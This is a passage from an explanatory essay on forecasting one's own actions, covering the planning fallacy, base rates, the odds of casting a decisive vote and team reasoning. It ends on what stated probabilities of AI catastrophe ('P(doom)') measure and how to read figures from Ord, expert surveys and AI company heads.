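| Sophisticated, with a way to bind himself | Accepts, pays and writes | 9.5 |
| Resolute | Accepts and writes | 10 |

The resolute planner does best, and he doesn't have to pay anyone to hold him to his plan. But once the book is on his desk, he would rather do something else, and it isn't obvious why a decision he made last month should count against that. McClennen answers that a person who reopens every plan does worse by his own standards than one who doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this debate with the one about possibilism, and reports that intuitions about such cases of self-interest are mixed, so they don't clearly favour the actualist.

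The sophisticated planner reasons as an actualist would. McClennen's resolute choice resembles possibilism but is in practice closer to securitism, combined with optimism about how much a present intention can secure. Under possibilism, Procrastinate should accept even if he is going to let the editor down, whereas resolute choice benefits only someone who will carry out the plan. How much an intention secures varies from person to person, and for Procrastinate the best evidence is whether he kept his earlier resolutions.

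### Resolving to do what you will probably fail to do

Using that evidence seems to undermine the resolution. A smoker who resolves to quit seems irrational if she expects to succeed and insincere if she expects to fail. Vavova left this puzzle open.

*Evidence and Agency* (Marušić, 2015) argues that if quitting matters to the smoker and is up to her, she can rationally believe that she will quit, even when the evidence makes failure likely. She answers the question of whether she will smoke by deciding whether to, and her reasons for believing that she will quit are her reasons for quitting. The view covers difficult actions but not impossible ones. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić says that no one can sensibly promise to do the impossible, because it isn't subject to anyone's agency.

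Evidentialists hold that people should believe only what their evidence supports. *The Promising Puzzle* defends this position and concludes that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. But it also argues that a person's evidence often supports her promise, even when many others have failed at the same thing. Suppose 100 people resolve to quit smoking. Thirty take medication and avoid friends who smoke, and 18 of them succeed. Of the other 70, only 7 succeed. The success rate for the whole group is 25%, but a woman who has done what those 30 did can, without ignoring any evidence, think she is 60% likely to succeed.

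That reply helps her only if she differs from the people who failed in some way that affects whether she succeeds. Sincerity isn't enough, because the failure rate for resolutions is measured among people who made them, and most of those who failed were sincere too.

If she has considered everything that sets her apart and her chance is still 25%, the evidentialist and Marušić really disagree. One response is to deny that a sincere resolution needs a belief in success. She can give herself a 25% chance and still mean to quit, much as a runner can try her hardest to beat someone faster. This works less well for promises, because a person who hears "I will" may rely on it. If the speaker privately thinks she has one chance in four, she should say so. Even so, Marušić is right that she can't use the 25% to decide whether to light the next cigarette.

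Resolutions also have to survive setbacks. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that people often abandon long projects because they lose confidence that more effort will bring success, rather than because their willpower fails. A person with grit needs stronger evidence than others do before she loses that confidence. Morton and Paul accept that failures and rejections are evidence against success, and conclude that some grit is rational, although much of it isn't.

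A novelist's rejections show how much room the evidence can leave. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that her book is publishable. If it is, she thinks each publisher has a 90% chance of rejecting it anyway, and if it isn't, all of them will. After ten rejections her credence should be

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

If publishers reject publishable books 97% of the time, the same ten rejections should leave her with a 0.42 probability that her book is publishable. She probably doesn't know which rejection rate is right, so she can read the evidence hopefully without being dishonest. Fifty more rejections would bring the probability below 0.15 at either rate. Morton and Paul add that reasoning so hopefully might be irrational under severe scarcity or oppression.

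*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that they neglect the person's freedom and have trouble connecting how she deliberates before she commits with how she deliberates afterwards. If six rejections would have been enough to stop the novelist from starting, they need to explain why she should require twenty to stop once she has started. The objection is strongest for someone deciding whether to begin, since she can foresee that she will become harder to discourage.

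### How well people forecast their own projects

In all these arguments the planner has some idea of how likely she is to follow through. The studies suggest that most people overestimate this likelihood.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their best guess. They also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so they understate the delay.

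The forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so the students who expected to take longer than others generally did, even though the forecasts were wrong about how long everyone would take.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this pattern the *planning fallacy* in 1979. A person can know that most projects like hers run late and still be confident that hers will go to plan. In later studies in the same article, the researchers looked for the cause. When people thought aloud while making predictions, they mostly described how the work would unfold and paid little attention to how earlier work had gone. They attributed their past delays to outside events that were unlikely to recur. When the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the optimism disappeared.

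In the last study, other people made the forecasts. They made more use of the person's record, but they overestimated how long the work would take. So the student's friend may be better informed about her habits but also too pessimistic about her. *Backward planning* lists later experiments in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, across a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

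People starting businesses seem to be more hopeful still. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, most of them within the previous fifteen months. Of these owners, 81% put their odds of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% put them at ten in ten. The average estimate was 8.1 in ten for their own business and 5.9 in ten for "any business like yours". While 68% rated their own chances higher than those of similar firms, 5% rated them lower. Owners with little preparation were as optimistic as those with a lot.

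Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years. That makes 8.1 look far too high, though the comparison is rough because Cooper and colleagues didn't follow these firms, each owner could decide what "succeeding" meant, and a business that changes hands may have been sold at a profit. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is harder to explain away, because the average owner can't have better prospects than their competitors, even though some owners do.

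Some of the owners who answered ten in ten may have been telling the interviewer what they had resolved to do rather than making a forecast. They had already put their savings into the business, and the typical owner was working at least 60 hours a week in it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, and that entrepreneurs tend to believe they control their own fate. If an owner was expressing a resolution, Marušić might not call her irrational, but her bank shouldn't rely on her answer when deciding whether to lend to her.

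### Using the record of similar projects

The usual remedy is to start from a *base rate*, the frequency of success among similar projects. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the method that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed in 2003. A planner collects a set of comparable projects, called a *reference class*, finds the distribution of the quantity she wants to predict, and compares her project with the set. Bent Flyvbjerg simplified this by comparing the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects.

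The Waterloo students, for example, took about 1.6 times (55.5/33.9) as long as they expected, so a student in the next year's course who expects to need 30 days might correct her estimate to 49. If she must be nearly sure of finishing in time, she should allow for a delay as long as the slowest students had. The forum essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar work has taken and leaving out whatever makes this project special, since the optimistic story is made up of those details.

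Choosing the class takes judgement. A founder opening a restaurant could compare it with all new businesses, with restaurants in her city, or with the two cafés she has run. The narrower classes resemble her project more closely but contain fewer cases. Narrowing the class produced the encouraging 60% among the smokers, and it would also give an excuse to a man who counts only the reviews he wrote on time. A sensible test is whether an outsider who didn't care about the result would have picked the same class.

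A base rate is also an overall probability, because it averages over everything the people in the reference class went on to do. Some businesses closed because of bad luck, and others because their owners lost interest. A founder can't exclude the second group just because she doesn't intend to lose interest, since few of those owners intended to either. She can exclude it if she has done something they didn't do that would have kept them going.

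### Decisions that need a single number

An overall probability of success doesn't help the student decide whether to study, but it does help with several decisions in any long plan.

A founder who used to be an accountant can keep her licence by paying 5. The licence is worth 20 to her if the company fails and nothing if it succeeds. If *p* is the company's chance of success, she should pay when (1 − p) × 20 is more than 5, that is, when *p* is below 0.75. She will let the licence lapse if she believes the average figure from Cooper and colleagues' survey, 0.81, but keep it if she starts from a base rate of 0.5. Insurance against failure works the same way, with the premium in place of the fee.

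A pair of conditional probabilities wouldn't serve her better here, because the licence doesn't affect whether the company succeeds. For this decision, the company's success or failure is a state of the world, just as the student's result was for the friend booking a table. Her own later choices are part of that state. She can fully intend to make them well and still pay the fee, just as a couple can sign a prenuptial agreement and still marry in earnest.

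Some fallback plans do change the odds. Suppose success is worth 100, and keeping the licence would make her try less hard, lowering her chance from 0.5 to 0.4. Keeping it would be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 47, and letting it lapse would be worth 50. A line of credit can raise the odds by helping the company through a bad year. For measures like these she needs P(success | measure) and P(success | no measure), and the original objection applies again. Cooper and colleagues worry that overoptimistic owners will neglect reserves, outside income and credit, although they say their evidence can't show whether this happens.

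To decide whether to start, she needs a probability of success that accounts for all her later choices. If she doesn't start, the company can't succeed, so starting raises its chance of success from zero to P(success | start). Suppose she is 59% likely to carry out her five-stage plan, the company has a 60% chance of success if she does and none if she doesn't, and her present job is worth 40.

P(success | start) = 0.59 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

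Starting is worth 35, so she should keep the job. Had she assumed that she would complete every stage, she would have valued the company at 60 and resigned. But she may be able to change the forecast. If an adviser who checked on her every month would make her 95% likely to complete each stage, her chance of success would be 0.77 × 0.6, or about 0.46. Even after paying the adviser 2, starting would be worth 44.

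She can use the same calculation to decide whether to quit. Suppose she started without an adviser and has finished three stages, and her old employer would still take her back. Two stages remain, so her chance of success is now 0.9² × 0.6, or about 0.49, and she should carry on. What she has already spent doesn't affect the decision. If a large competitor has opened next door and the 0.6 has fallen to 0.4, her chance is about 0.32 and she should go back to her old job.

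People who fund projects have to forecast choices that other people will make. Suppose a foundation can give the same grant to either of two projects that would be equally valuable if they succeeded. The first has a 0.6 chance of success with the grant and 0.5 without it, because other donors would step in. The second has a 0.3 chance with the grant and none without it. The foundation should fund the second, because the grant raises its chance by 0.3 and the first project's by only 0.1. An investor who profits only from companies she has put money into would instead compare 0.6 with 0.3 and, if the terms were the same, choose the first. All four probabilities average over what the people running the projects will do later, which neither the foundation nor the investor can decide for them. The founders' own estimates would probably be too high, averaging about eight in ten.

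## Does the objection hold when you are only a small part of the cause?

The student and the founder have a lot of control over whether they succeed. But people also ask for the probability of wars, elections and catastrophes, which depend on the choices of millions. Some people refuse to state a P(doom), their probability that the world ends, because they think a probability that depends on one's own actions makes no sense. One blunt reply is to ask whether they really think they can personally change that probability by more than a couple of percent.

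Let *d* be the difference between a person's highest and lowest conditional probabilities of success. Her overall probability must lie between the two, so people who agree about everything except what she will do can't disagree about it by more than *d*. For the student *d* is 0.5, which leaves room for large disagreements. But *d* is only 0.02 for a man who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.29 if he does everything he can to prevent it and 0.31 if he does the worst he can. He can say "30%" without predicting his own behaviour and, by his own estimates, be off by at most one percentage point.

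Levi and Spohn could still object to an exact P(doom), because it would reveal an option-credence, but nobody states P(doom) exactly. When the student gives her chance of passing as 0.60, to the nearest hundredth, anyone who knows her two conditional probabilities can work out that she thinks she is between 59% and 61% likely to study. The man's 0.30, rounded the same way, shows only that he thinks he is between 25% and 75% likely to do his best. Some people think their own actions change the chance of doom by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so their rounded figure reveals almost nothing about what they expect to do.

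The size of *d* depends on how much of a person's future she is treating as open. A young researcher's decision about how to spend this evening has almost no effect on whether the world suffers a catastrophe in thirty years, but her decision about what to do with her career might have a larger effect. A small *d* doesn't mean that she knows the probability well. She may have no idea whether it is nearer 5% or 50%, but very little of that uncertainty is about what she will do.

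### One vote in sixty million

Elections are one of the few cases in which someone has calculated how much an ordinary person's action changes the outcome. A vote decides an American presidential election only if the voter's state is necessary for an electoral college majority and the vote in that state is tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probability that a state would be necessary by the probability that its vote would be tied if it were, using forecasts made a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

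The forecaster Pierre-Antoine Kremp repeated the calculation in 2016. He gave New Hampshire a 4% chance of being necessary, and a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie if it was, which multiply to 1 in a million. He got the second figure by using a bell-shaped curve for the margin and reading off its height at zero. A tie would have the same chance if the margin could be any of 40,000 equally likely numbers, including zero.

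In Gelman (2016), a post presenting these results, the probability of casting the deciding vote in the safest states is one in a billion or lower. A reader objected that such numbers were meaningless, since a voter is much more likely to choke to death on a hot dog before polling day. Gelman agreed that the one-in-a-billion figures depend heavily on the model, but defended the one-in-a-million figures because anyone can check them by counting the realistic results in a state. A 3 in 100,000 chance of dying tomorrow hardly changes the probability of casting the deciding vote, since it multiplies that probability by 0.99997.

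His answer applies beyond elections. A person can be very unsure how likely a catastrophe is and still have good reason to think that her action would make it slightly less likely. Her tiny influence need not be lost in that uncertainty, though people sometimes say it must be.

A voter in New Hampshire who says that her candidate has a 60% chance is therefore in nearly the same position as a foreign journalist who says it. Whether she votes changes the probability only in the sixth decimal place. For her, the first charge, that nobody can rationally hold an overall probability while choosing, hardly matters in practice.

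### Small chances and large stakes

She should still act when *d* multiplied by the value of success is greater than the cost of acting, and in an election that value can be enormous. Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth an average of $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in total. A 1 in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth $500 and a 1 in 10 million chance is worth $3,000, either of which would justify spending an hour in a queue to vote.

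This works only if she cares about the other 300 million people. Her own $100 multiplied by 1 in 60 million is much less than a cent. Gelman thinks concern for others can make voting rational, and says people are known to vote for what they believe is best for the country.

She also has to be right about which candidate is better. Suppose she thinks her candidate is 60% likely to be worth $30 billion more than the other and 40% likely to be worth $30 billion less. Her vote is then worth (0.6 − 0.4) × $500 = $100. The same discount applies to people trying to prevent a catastrophe, who often disagree about which of their projects reduce the risk and which increase it.

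The blunt reply about P(doom) justifies stating the number, but it is not a reason to do nothing, because a small change in probability can have a large expected value. About 8 billion people are alive, so someone who could lower the chance of human extinction by two percentage points would save 160 million lives in expectation, and someone who could lower it by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000.

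This kind of reasoning has a limit. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger with no weapon who asks for his victim's wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. A vote is a better bet than the mugger's promise because pollsters have measured how close elections are. Nobody has comparable data on how much one person's career changes the risk from AI, so even if an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable, it deserves much less confidence than an estimate of the same size about a vote.

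### Counting the people who think like you

The voter's *d* is small because it counts only her own vote. Some decision theorists think it should also include some other people's votes. If thousands of people weigh the same considerations in much the same way, they will tend to reach the same decision, so when she decides to vote, she can expect many of them to vote too.

The argument is strongest for exact copies. Suppose the police hold two identical computer programs in separate cells and give them the same information. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, it goes free and the other gets ten. A program does better by confessing whatever its twin does, so causal decision theory recommends confessing. But the two programs can't choose differently, so the only possible results are one year each and five years each. David Lewis pointed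 out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin as the predictor.

Evidential decision theory recommends silence, and so does *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An agent following the functional theory compares what would happen if its way of deciding produced each possible answer everywhere it is used. *On Functional Decision Theory* bases this approach on judging a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the agent who has it, and programs that stay silent with their twins spend less time in prison.

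Citizens aren't copies of one another, but a weak link between one voter's decision and many other people's could still make a large difference to her *d*. Imagine an election in which each vote has a 1 in a million chance of being decisive, and a million other people support her candidate. Suppose voting would make her 0.1 percentage points more confident that each of them will vote. She should then expect 1,000 more of them to vote if she votes than if she doesn't, and her *d* rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in a thousand.

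Those thousand votes belong in the bound on her forecast if they really are linked to her action, even though she doesn't cause any of them. The conditional probabilities behind the forecast include whatever she would learn about other people from her own action. A causal theorist will say that she shouldn't count votes she doesn't cause. He may be right about what she should do, but the bound is the same whichever decision theory is correct.

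A comment on *Three reasons to cooperate* expects the effects of correlated decisions to be minor in practice because the logical connection between two people's decisions seems easily broken. Two people may both decide to vote, one out of habit and the other after an argument with her brother. If the second had decided differently, there is no reason to think the first would have too. But people share an evolutionary history, go to similar schools, read the same articles and talk to each other, which makes their decisions more alike.

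Those shared causes support the argument less than they appear to. The voter already knows that she cares about politics, that she is tired, and that it is raining. She can use these facts to estimate how many people like her will turn out before she decides whether to vote. The argument works only if her decision is further evidence about their turnout, and it may add very little to what she already knows. And if her decision to vote is evidence that conscientious people are voting, that includes conscientious people on the other side, so the extra votes may cancel out.

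Nobody has measured how much correlation is left once a person accounts for what she knows about herself. With a million people involved, the amount greatly affects the value of her vote but has less effect on her forecast. Even the invented figure of 0.1 percentage points gives a *d* of only 0.001, so she can still say "60%" without predicting whether she will vote. For a *d* of 0.1, her own decision would have to make her about ten percentage points more confident that each of the million will vote, which seems far too much for strangers.

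### Deciding as a group

Another argument against the bound is that it applies to individuals, when perhaps we should ask what humanity should do collectively. No single person can do much about a catastrophe, but humanity could prevent many of them.

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a theory of this, called *team reasoning*. Their main example is a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose "high" or "low". They get 10 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost everyone sees at once that they should choose high. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why, because under it each player should choose high only if the other is likely enough to, and the other's choice depends on hers in the same way. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks which pair of choices would be best for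 both of them, sees that it is for both to choose high, and so chooses high.

The team reasoner asks what she and her partner should do together, and her own action is one part of the answer. This differs from the argument about correlation because she doesn't treat her choice as evidence about her partner's.

A larger example shows how being only a small part of the cause changes *d*. Ten households live behind a river bank, and a flood is coming. The bank will hold with probability 0.9 if every household sandbags its own stretch, and 0.2 if anyone leaves a gap. Each house is worth 100 to its owners, and sandbagging costs each household 5. How much one household can raise the probability that the bank holds depends on how likely the other nine are to sandbag their stretches.

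| Chance that each other household sandbags | Chance that all nine do | Difference one household makes | Worth to that household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A household that thinks its neighbours are 50% likely to lay sandbags has almost no influence, so by its own calculation it should go to bed. If all ten reason this way, they all go to bed, and each is right that its own sandbags would have made no difference. Yet together the ten can raise the chance that the bank holds from 0.2 to 0.9, so their *d* as a group is 0.7, which is larger than the student's.

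Each household should sandbag if each of the others is more than about 75% likely to. Team reasoning doesn't change that figure in this example, but it changes what each household needs to be confident about. A household thinking only for itself has to guess whether the others will sandbag, which depends on what they guess about everyone else. If it thinks as part of the group, it only has to judge whether the others do too, because then they will see the same plan and follow it.

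Bacharach held that whether people think as "I" or "we" depends on how they frame the situation, and that a team reasoner should allow for the chance that some members don't share her frame. Sugden held that a member has reason to follow the team's plan only if she has some assurance that the others will too. So a group can decide as one when its members know the plan and have good grounds to expect each other to carry it out. The ten households can arrange this in a short meeting. An army, a company or a parliament has standing rules for it. Eight billion people can't all meet and have no such rules, although governments sometimes create a partial substitute with a treaty and inspectors.

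Humanity *could* avoid a catastrophe if everyone cooperated, which is a good reason to try to build the means of cooperating. But no one person controls the result, and someone who sandbags her stretch alone, because "we" ought to, wastes 5. Until the means of cooperating exist, she can reasonably treat most of what other people will do as part of the world she is forecasting.

### The citizen and the minister

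Suppose a treaty has a 0.7 chance of coming into force if a certain country backs it and 0.1 if it doesn't. Commentators think the country is 50% likely to back it, so their overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

A citizen who says that the treaty has a 40% chance of success is making a fair forecast, because even a letter to his representative would change the chance very little. Now suppose the foreign minister, who alone decides whether her country backs the treaty, gives the same number in an interview. She may have taken it from the same commentators, and it may be well calibrated. But her decision determines whether the chance is 10% or 70%, and people listening want to know what she will do. She should say that the treaty will probably succeed if her country backs it and probably fail if it doesn't, and then say whether she will back it or that she hasn't decided.

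She can still give the 40% figure to staff who must book a venue for the signing before she decides. Giving it to the public is an evasion, because they have asked her for a decision.

If a cabinet of twenty-one makes the decision, each member might object that she has only one vote. When the other twenty are each equally likely to vote either way, the chance that they split ten to ten is about 0.18, so her vote changes the treaty's chances by 0.18 × 0.6, or about 0.11. That is much less than 0.6, but more than a hundred thousand times the effect the New Hampshire voter could have on her election. The cabinet also meets the conditions for deciding as a group, since its members sit around a table and are bound by the result. If all twenty-one ministers told reporters that the treaty had a 40% chance of succeeding, the cabinet as a whole would be avoiding the question, even though each minister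 would be describing the others accurately.

The head of an AI laboratory can make a more serious version of the protest by saying that if her company stopped, a rival would take its place and the risk would be the same. She is claiming that her *d* is small, which could be true. But to defend that claim, she has to compare the risk if her company stops with the risk if it carries on, and an overall probability of catastrophe doesn't provide that comparison. Also, if she says publicly that nobody else will slow down, her rivals will reasonably infer that she won't either, and become less willing to slow down themselves.

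A person's influence over the outcome can also change within a day. A minister who argues for the treaty in the morning shouldn't use the commentators' 40% as an excuse. If the cabinet votes against it at noon and she can't reopen the question, she is only making a forecast when she tells a friend that evening that the treaty has a 10% chance.

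## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe measure?

The minister and the citizen at least know what event their 40% refers to, since a treaty either comes into force or doesn't. People who state a P(doom) often specify less. They may be assuming that governments will work hard to prevent a catastrophe or that they will do nothing, or they may be relying on their own forecast of what governments will do.

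The term "p(doom)" began as forum slang. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use it, in about 2009. In a comment the next year, he warned readers not to ask about "p(DOOM)" at an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. AI safety researchers were using the term in published conversations by late 2021. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* says it became more widely known in 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI, and that everyone in the AI world now has a number.

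### One person, three numbers

Suppose a woman who works on AI policy thinks the risk of catastrophe this century is 10% if governments take strong international action and 50% if they don't. She thinks strong action is 25% likely. Her overall probability of catastrophe is

0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.025 + 0.375 = 0.40.

If someone asks for her P(doom), she can honestly say 10%, the risk given a response; 50%, the risk given no response; or 40%, the risk all things considered. The 40% is an overall probability like the student's 0.60, but of disaster instead of success.

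She might give the 50% at a rally for a treaty, the 10% to diplomats who wonder whether a treaty is worthwhile, and the 40% to a friend who collects forecasts. Someone who compared the three would think she kept changing her mind, and averaging them would give 33%, which isn't her answer to any of the questions.

A low estimate can also mislead, and this does more damage. A man thinks the risk of catastrophe is 90% if companies race ahead and 2% if humanity slows down, but he is 95% sure that humanity will slow down, because he can't believe people would be so reckless. His overall figure is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 6%. His colleague thinks AI is fairly safe and puts the risk at 6% whatever anyone does. They give the same P(doom), but the man thinks slowing down removes 88 percentage points of risk and his colleague thinks it removes none. If a government took the man's 6% as a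 reason not to slow down, it would be choosing the course he thinks carries a 90% risk. Critics of the term P(doom) report meeting people who reason as he does.

### Which question the well-known estimates answer

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming century. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and other permanent losses. His estimate is one of the most influential, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) repeats it in its review of earlier work.

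Ord is unusual in explaining which reading he intends. His figures allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the risks grow, and he writes that they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the total risk from all causes to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets, but he expects us to remove one before pulling the trigger and thinks we might just remove the other if we really try. With six chambers, the risk is two in six with no further response, one in six all things considered, and close to zero with the best response.

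His figure for AI also depends on whether the technology arrives. He starts from a roughly even chance that someone develops AI agents within the century that outperform humans at almost every task. If all of his AI risk comes from such agents, his overall figure of one in ten implies a one in five risk if they are developed. Someone who asks about the risk "from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) may mean the one in five.

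Almost four years after the book appeared, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reassessed the main risks and separated two reasons why an estimate can change. The existential risk from climate change has fallen partly because people's actions kept emissions below the worst pathways in scientists' projections. It has also fallen because scientists learned more about how sensitive the climate already was. They used to think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. They have since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, which makes extreme warming look less likely.

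P(doom) can also change in either way. Suppose the policy researcher's figure drops from 40% to 30%. She may now think strong action is 50% likely instead of 25%, while still putting the risk at 10% with strong action and 50% without it. Or she may have read new research that persuades her that the risk without strong action is only about 37%. In the first case, strong action is as necessary as before, and a government that relaxed because the figure fell would undo the reason it fell. In the second, strong action would reduce the risk by less than she had thought.

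Most other estimates come with less explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The question did not specify what governments or companies would do, so each researcher had to decide whether to count on a response, and the median combines answers that may rest on different assumptions.

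Another version of the question was only about disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI systems. The median answer was higher, at 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. It would therefore be unwise to read much into a gap of a few percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defined the event more tightly in a 2022 tournament, where extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. This question also set no condition on policy, so a forecaster who followed the wording would have answered all things considered, including whatever treaties, bans and accidents she expected.

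The heads of AI companies usually give their figures in interviews. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimates of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI at about 10–25%. The blog post *On AI Doom* attributes 25% to Amodei, for a "really, really bad outcome", and 20% to Musk, for human extinction. These figures circulate without any stated conditions, and Amodei's and Musk's refer to different events. The meaning of Amodei's 25% also depends on whether it assumes that Anthropic carries on as it is.

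Eliezer Yudkowsky is at the top of the range, at roughly 95–100% according to Cosmos Institute. But the claim he and Nate Soares defend in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is conditional. In the passage that *counting arguments and ai* quotes, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". This leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. A reader could accept this prediction and still have a P(doom) of 10% if she were 90% confident that governments would stop the attempt and saw no other serious danger.

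The forum essay *In partial defence of p(doom)* shows that a brief explanation can make a figure clear. It puts the risk at around 80% and attributes most of the other 20% to the chance that the US government will stop anyone in the world from creating superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The rest is the chance that the author is completely wrong. If government intervention accounts for 17 of those 20 points, the risk without it would be 0.80 / 0.83, or about 96%. So the essay's 80% and Yudkowsky's 95% or more could reflect nearly the same view of the technology but different expectations of the US government.

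At the other extreme, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a figure of under 1% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Different expectations about governments can't plausibly explain the whole gap between that and 95%. The survey found that experts disagree partly because some have had much more exposure than others to the main ideas of AI safety.

Speakers also differ in how much they defer to other people. Cosmos Institute puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts it above 50%. Both are fair, because Hinton has explained that his own view is above 50% but that he gives a lower figure to account for colleagues who think the risk is smaller. This is sensible if he wants to be right, but it can distort an average of several people's estimates. Suppose one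 researcher says 10%, and a second, whose own analysis points to 50%, hears this and says 30%. Their stated estimates average 20%, while their independent estimates average 30%. The stated average is lower because it counts the first researcher's opinion twice.

### Whether one number conceals a choice

Nielsen thinks the risk from superintelligence is serious, but he calls the probability of doom a "badly misleading" concept because the outcome depends on choices humanity can make. He thinks some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades, probably even without superintelligence, through nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, while others would make it extremely unlikely. He would rather work out which choices lead to a good future and make them. In his view, the number serves mainly as marketing. When a respected person announces a very high or very low figure, other people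 wonder why, but they don't understand the problem any better.

In the policy researcher's case, the complaint is that 40% leaves out her most important belief, that governments can move the risk between 10% and 50%. Other critics say that people come to treat the figure as a constant of nature. Nielsen's point holds even if each person's own influence is tiny, since his subject is what humanity can do. The researcher's personal *d* may be a hundredth of a percentage point, but strong international action makes a difference of 40 points.

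One reply is that people often forecast wars and epidemics, which also depend on human choices. They ask whether their side is winning a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals. Few would call these questions confused, even though the decisions of generals and health ministers strongly affect the answers.

The comparison does show that the number is legitimate, but as with the citizen and the minister, which probability is useful depends on who is asking. A family deciding whether to leave a city should ask how likely the city is to fall, while the general defending it needs to know how likely it is to fall if he holds the river and how likely if he retreats. Most people who ask about P(doom) are in the family's position. The people Nielsen complained about worked at AI companies, which puts them closer to the general's position.

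The effect of stating a probability also depends on who hears it. A stranger who guesses that a couple have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years is making a forecast. If the husband says the same thing to his wife, she may reasonably take it as evidence about his commitment and raise her own estimate, and he may then raise his. Similarly, if heads of state tell each other that they don't expect anyone to slow down AI development, each may take this as evidence of what the others intend and expect a slowdown even less.

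Defenders also say that the number already includes our power to respond. The policy researcher's 40% allows for a 25% chance of strong action, just as Ord's one in ten allows for the efforts he expects. This is mathematically right, so an overall probability need not treat the future as fixed. But only an all-things-considered figure includes our response, and some of the term's critics suspect that many speakers are giving the risk if nobody does anything. Ord himself says that people often estimate future risks by assuming business as usual. A listener can't tell from the number alone which kind of estimate it is. If a government hears 40%, decides that the risk is acceptable and does nothing, the risk rises to 50%.

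A third reply is that a person can think a catastrophe likely and still spend her working life trying to prevent it. Similarly, the captain of a high-school football team playing an exhibition match against top professionals should try as hard as he can to win, and look for strange tactics that might work, but he would be foolish to expect to win. People tend to use "optimistic" to describe both a forecast and a person's determination, so they take a gloomy forecast as a sign that the speaker has given up.

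This is a good answer to the charge that a high P(doom) is fatalistic in itself. How listeners behave after hearing the odds is a separate question, and experiments on it have had mixed results. But the captain also has to choose his tactics, and expecting to lose doesn't help him do that. He needs to know which tactics would make a heavy defeat a little less likely.

It is harder to say whether the heads of the AI companies resemble the captain. *The Economics of p(doom)* observes that they quote high estimates but "stay firmly on the path of unabated AI development". They might be fatalists, as Nielsen suspects. They might believe that rivals would take their place, so stopping would hardly change the risk. Or they might think the benefits are worth a 20% chance of disaster. An estimate of 20% fits all three explanations, though the public would judge each one very differently.

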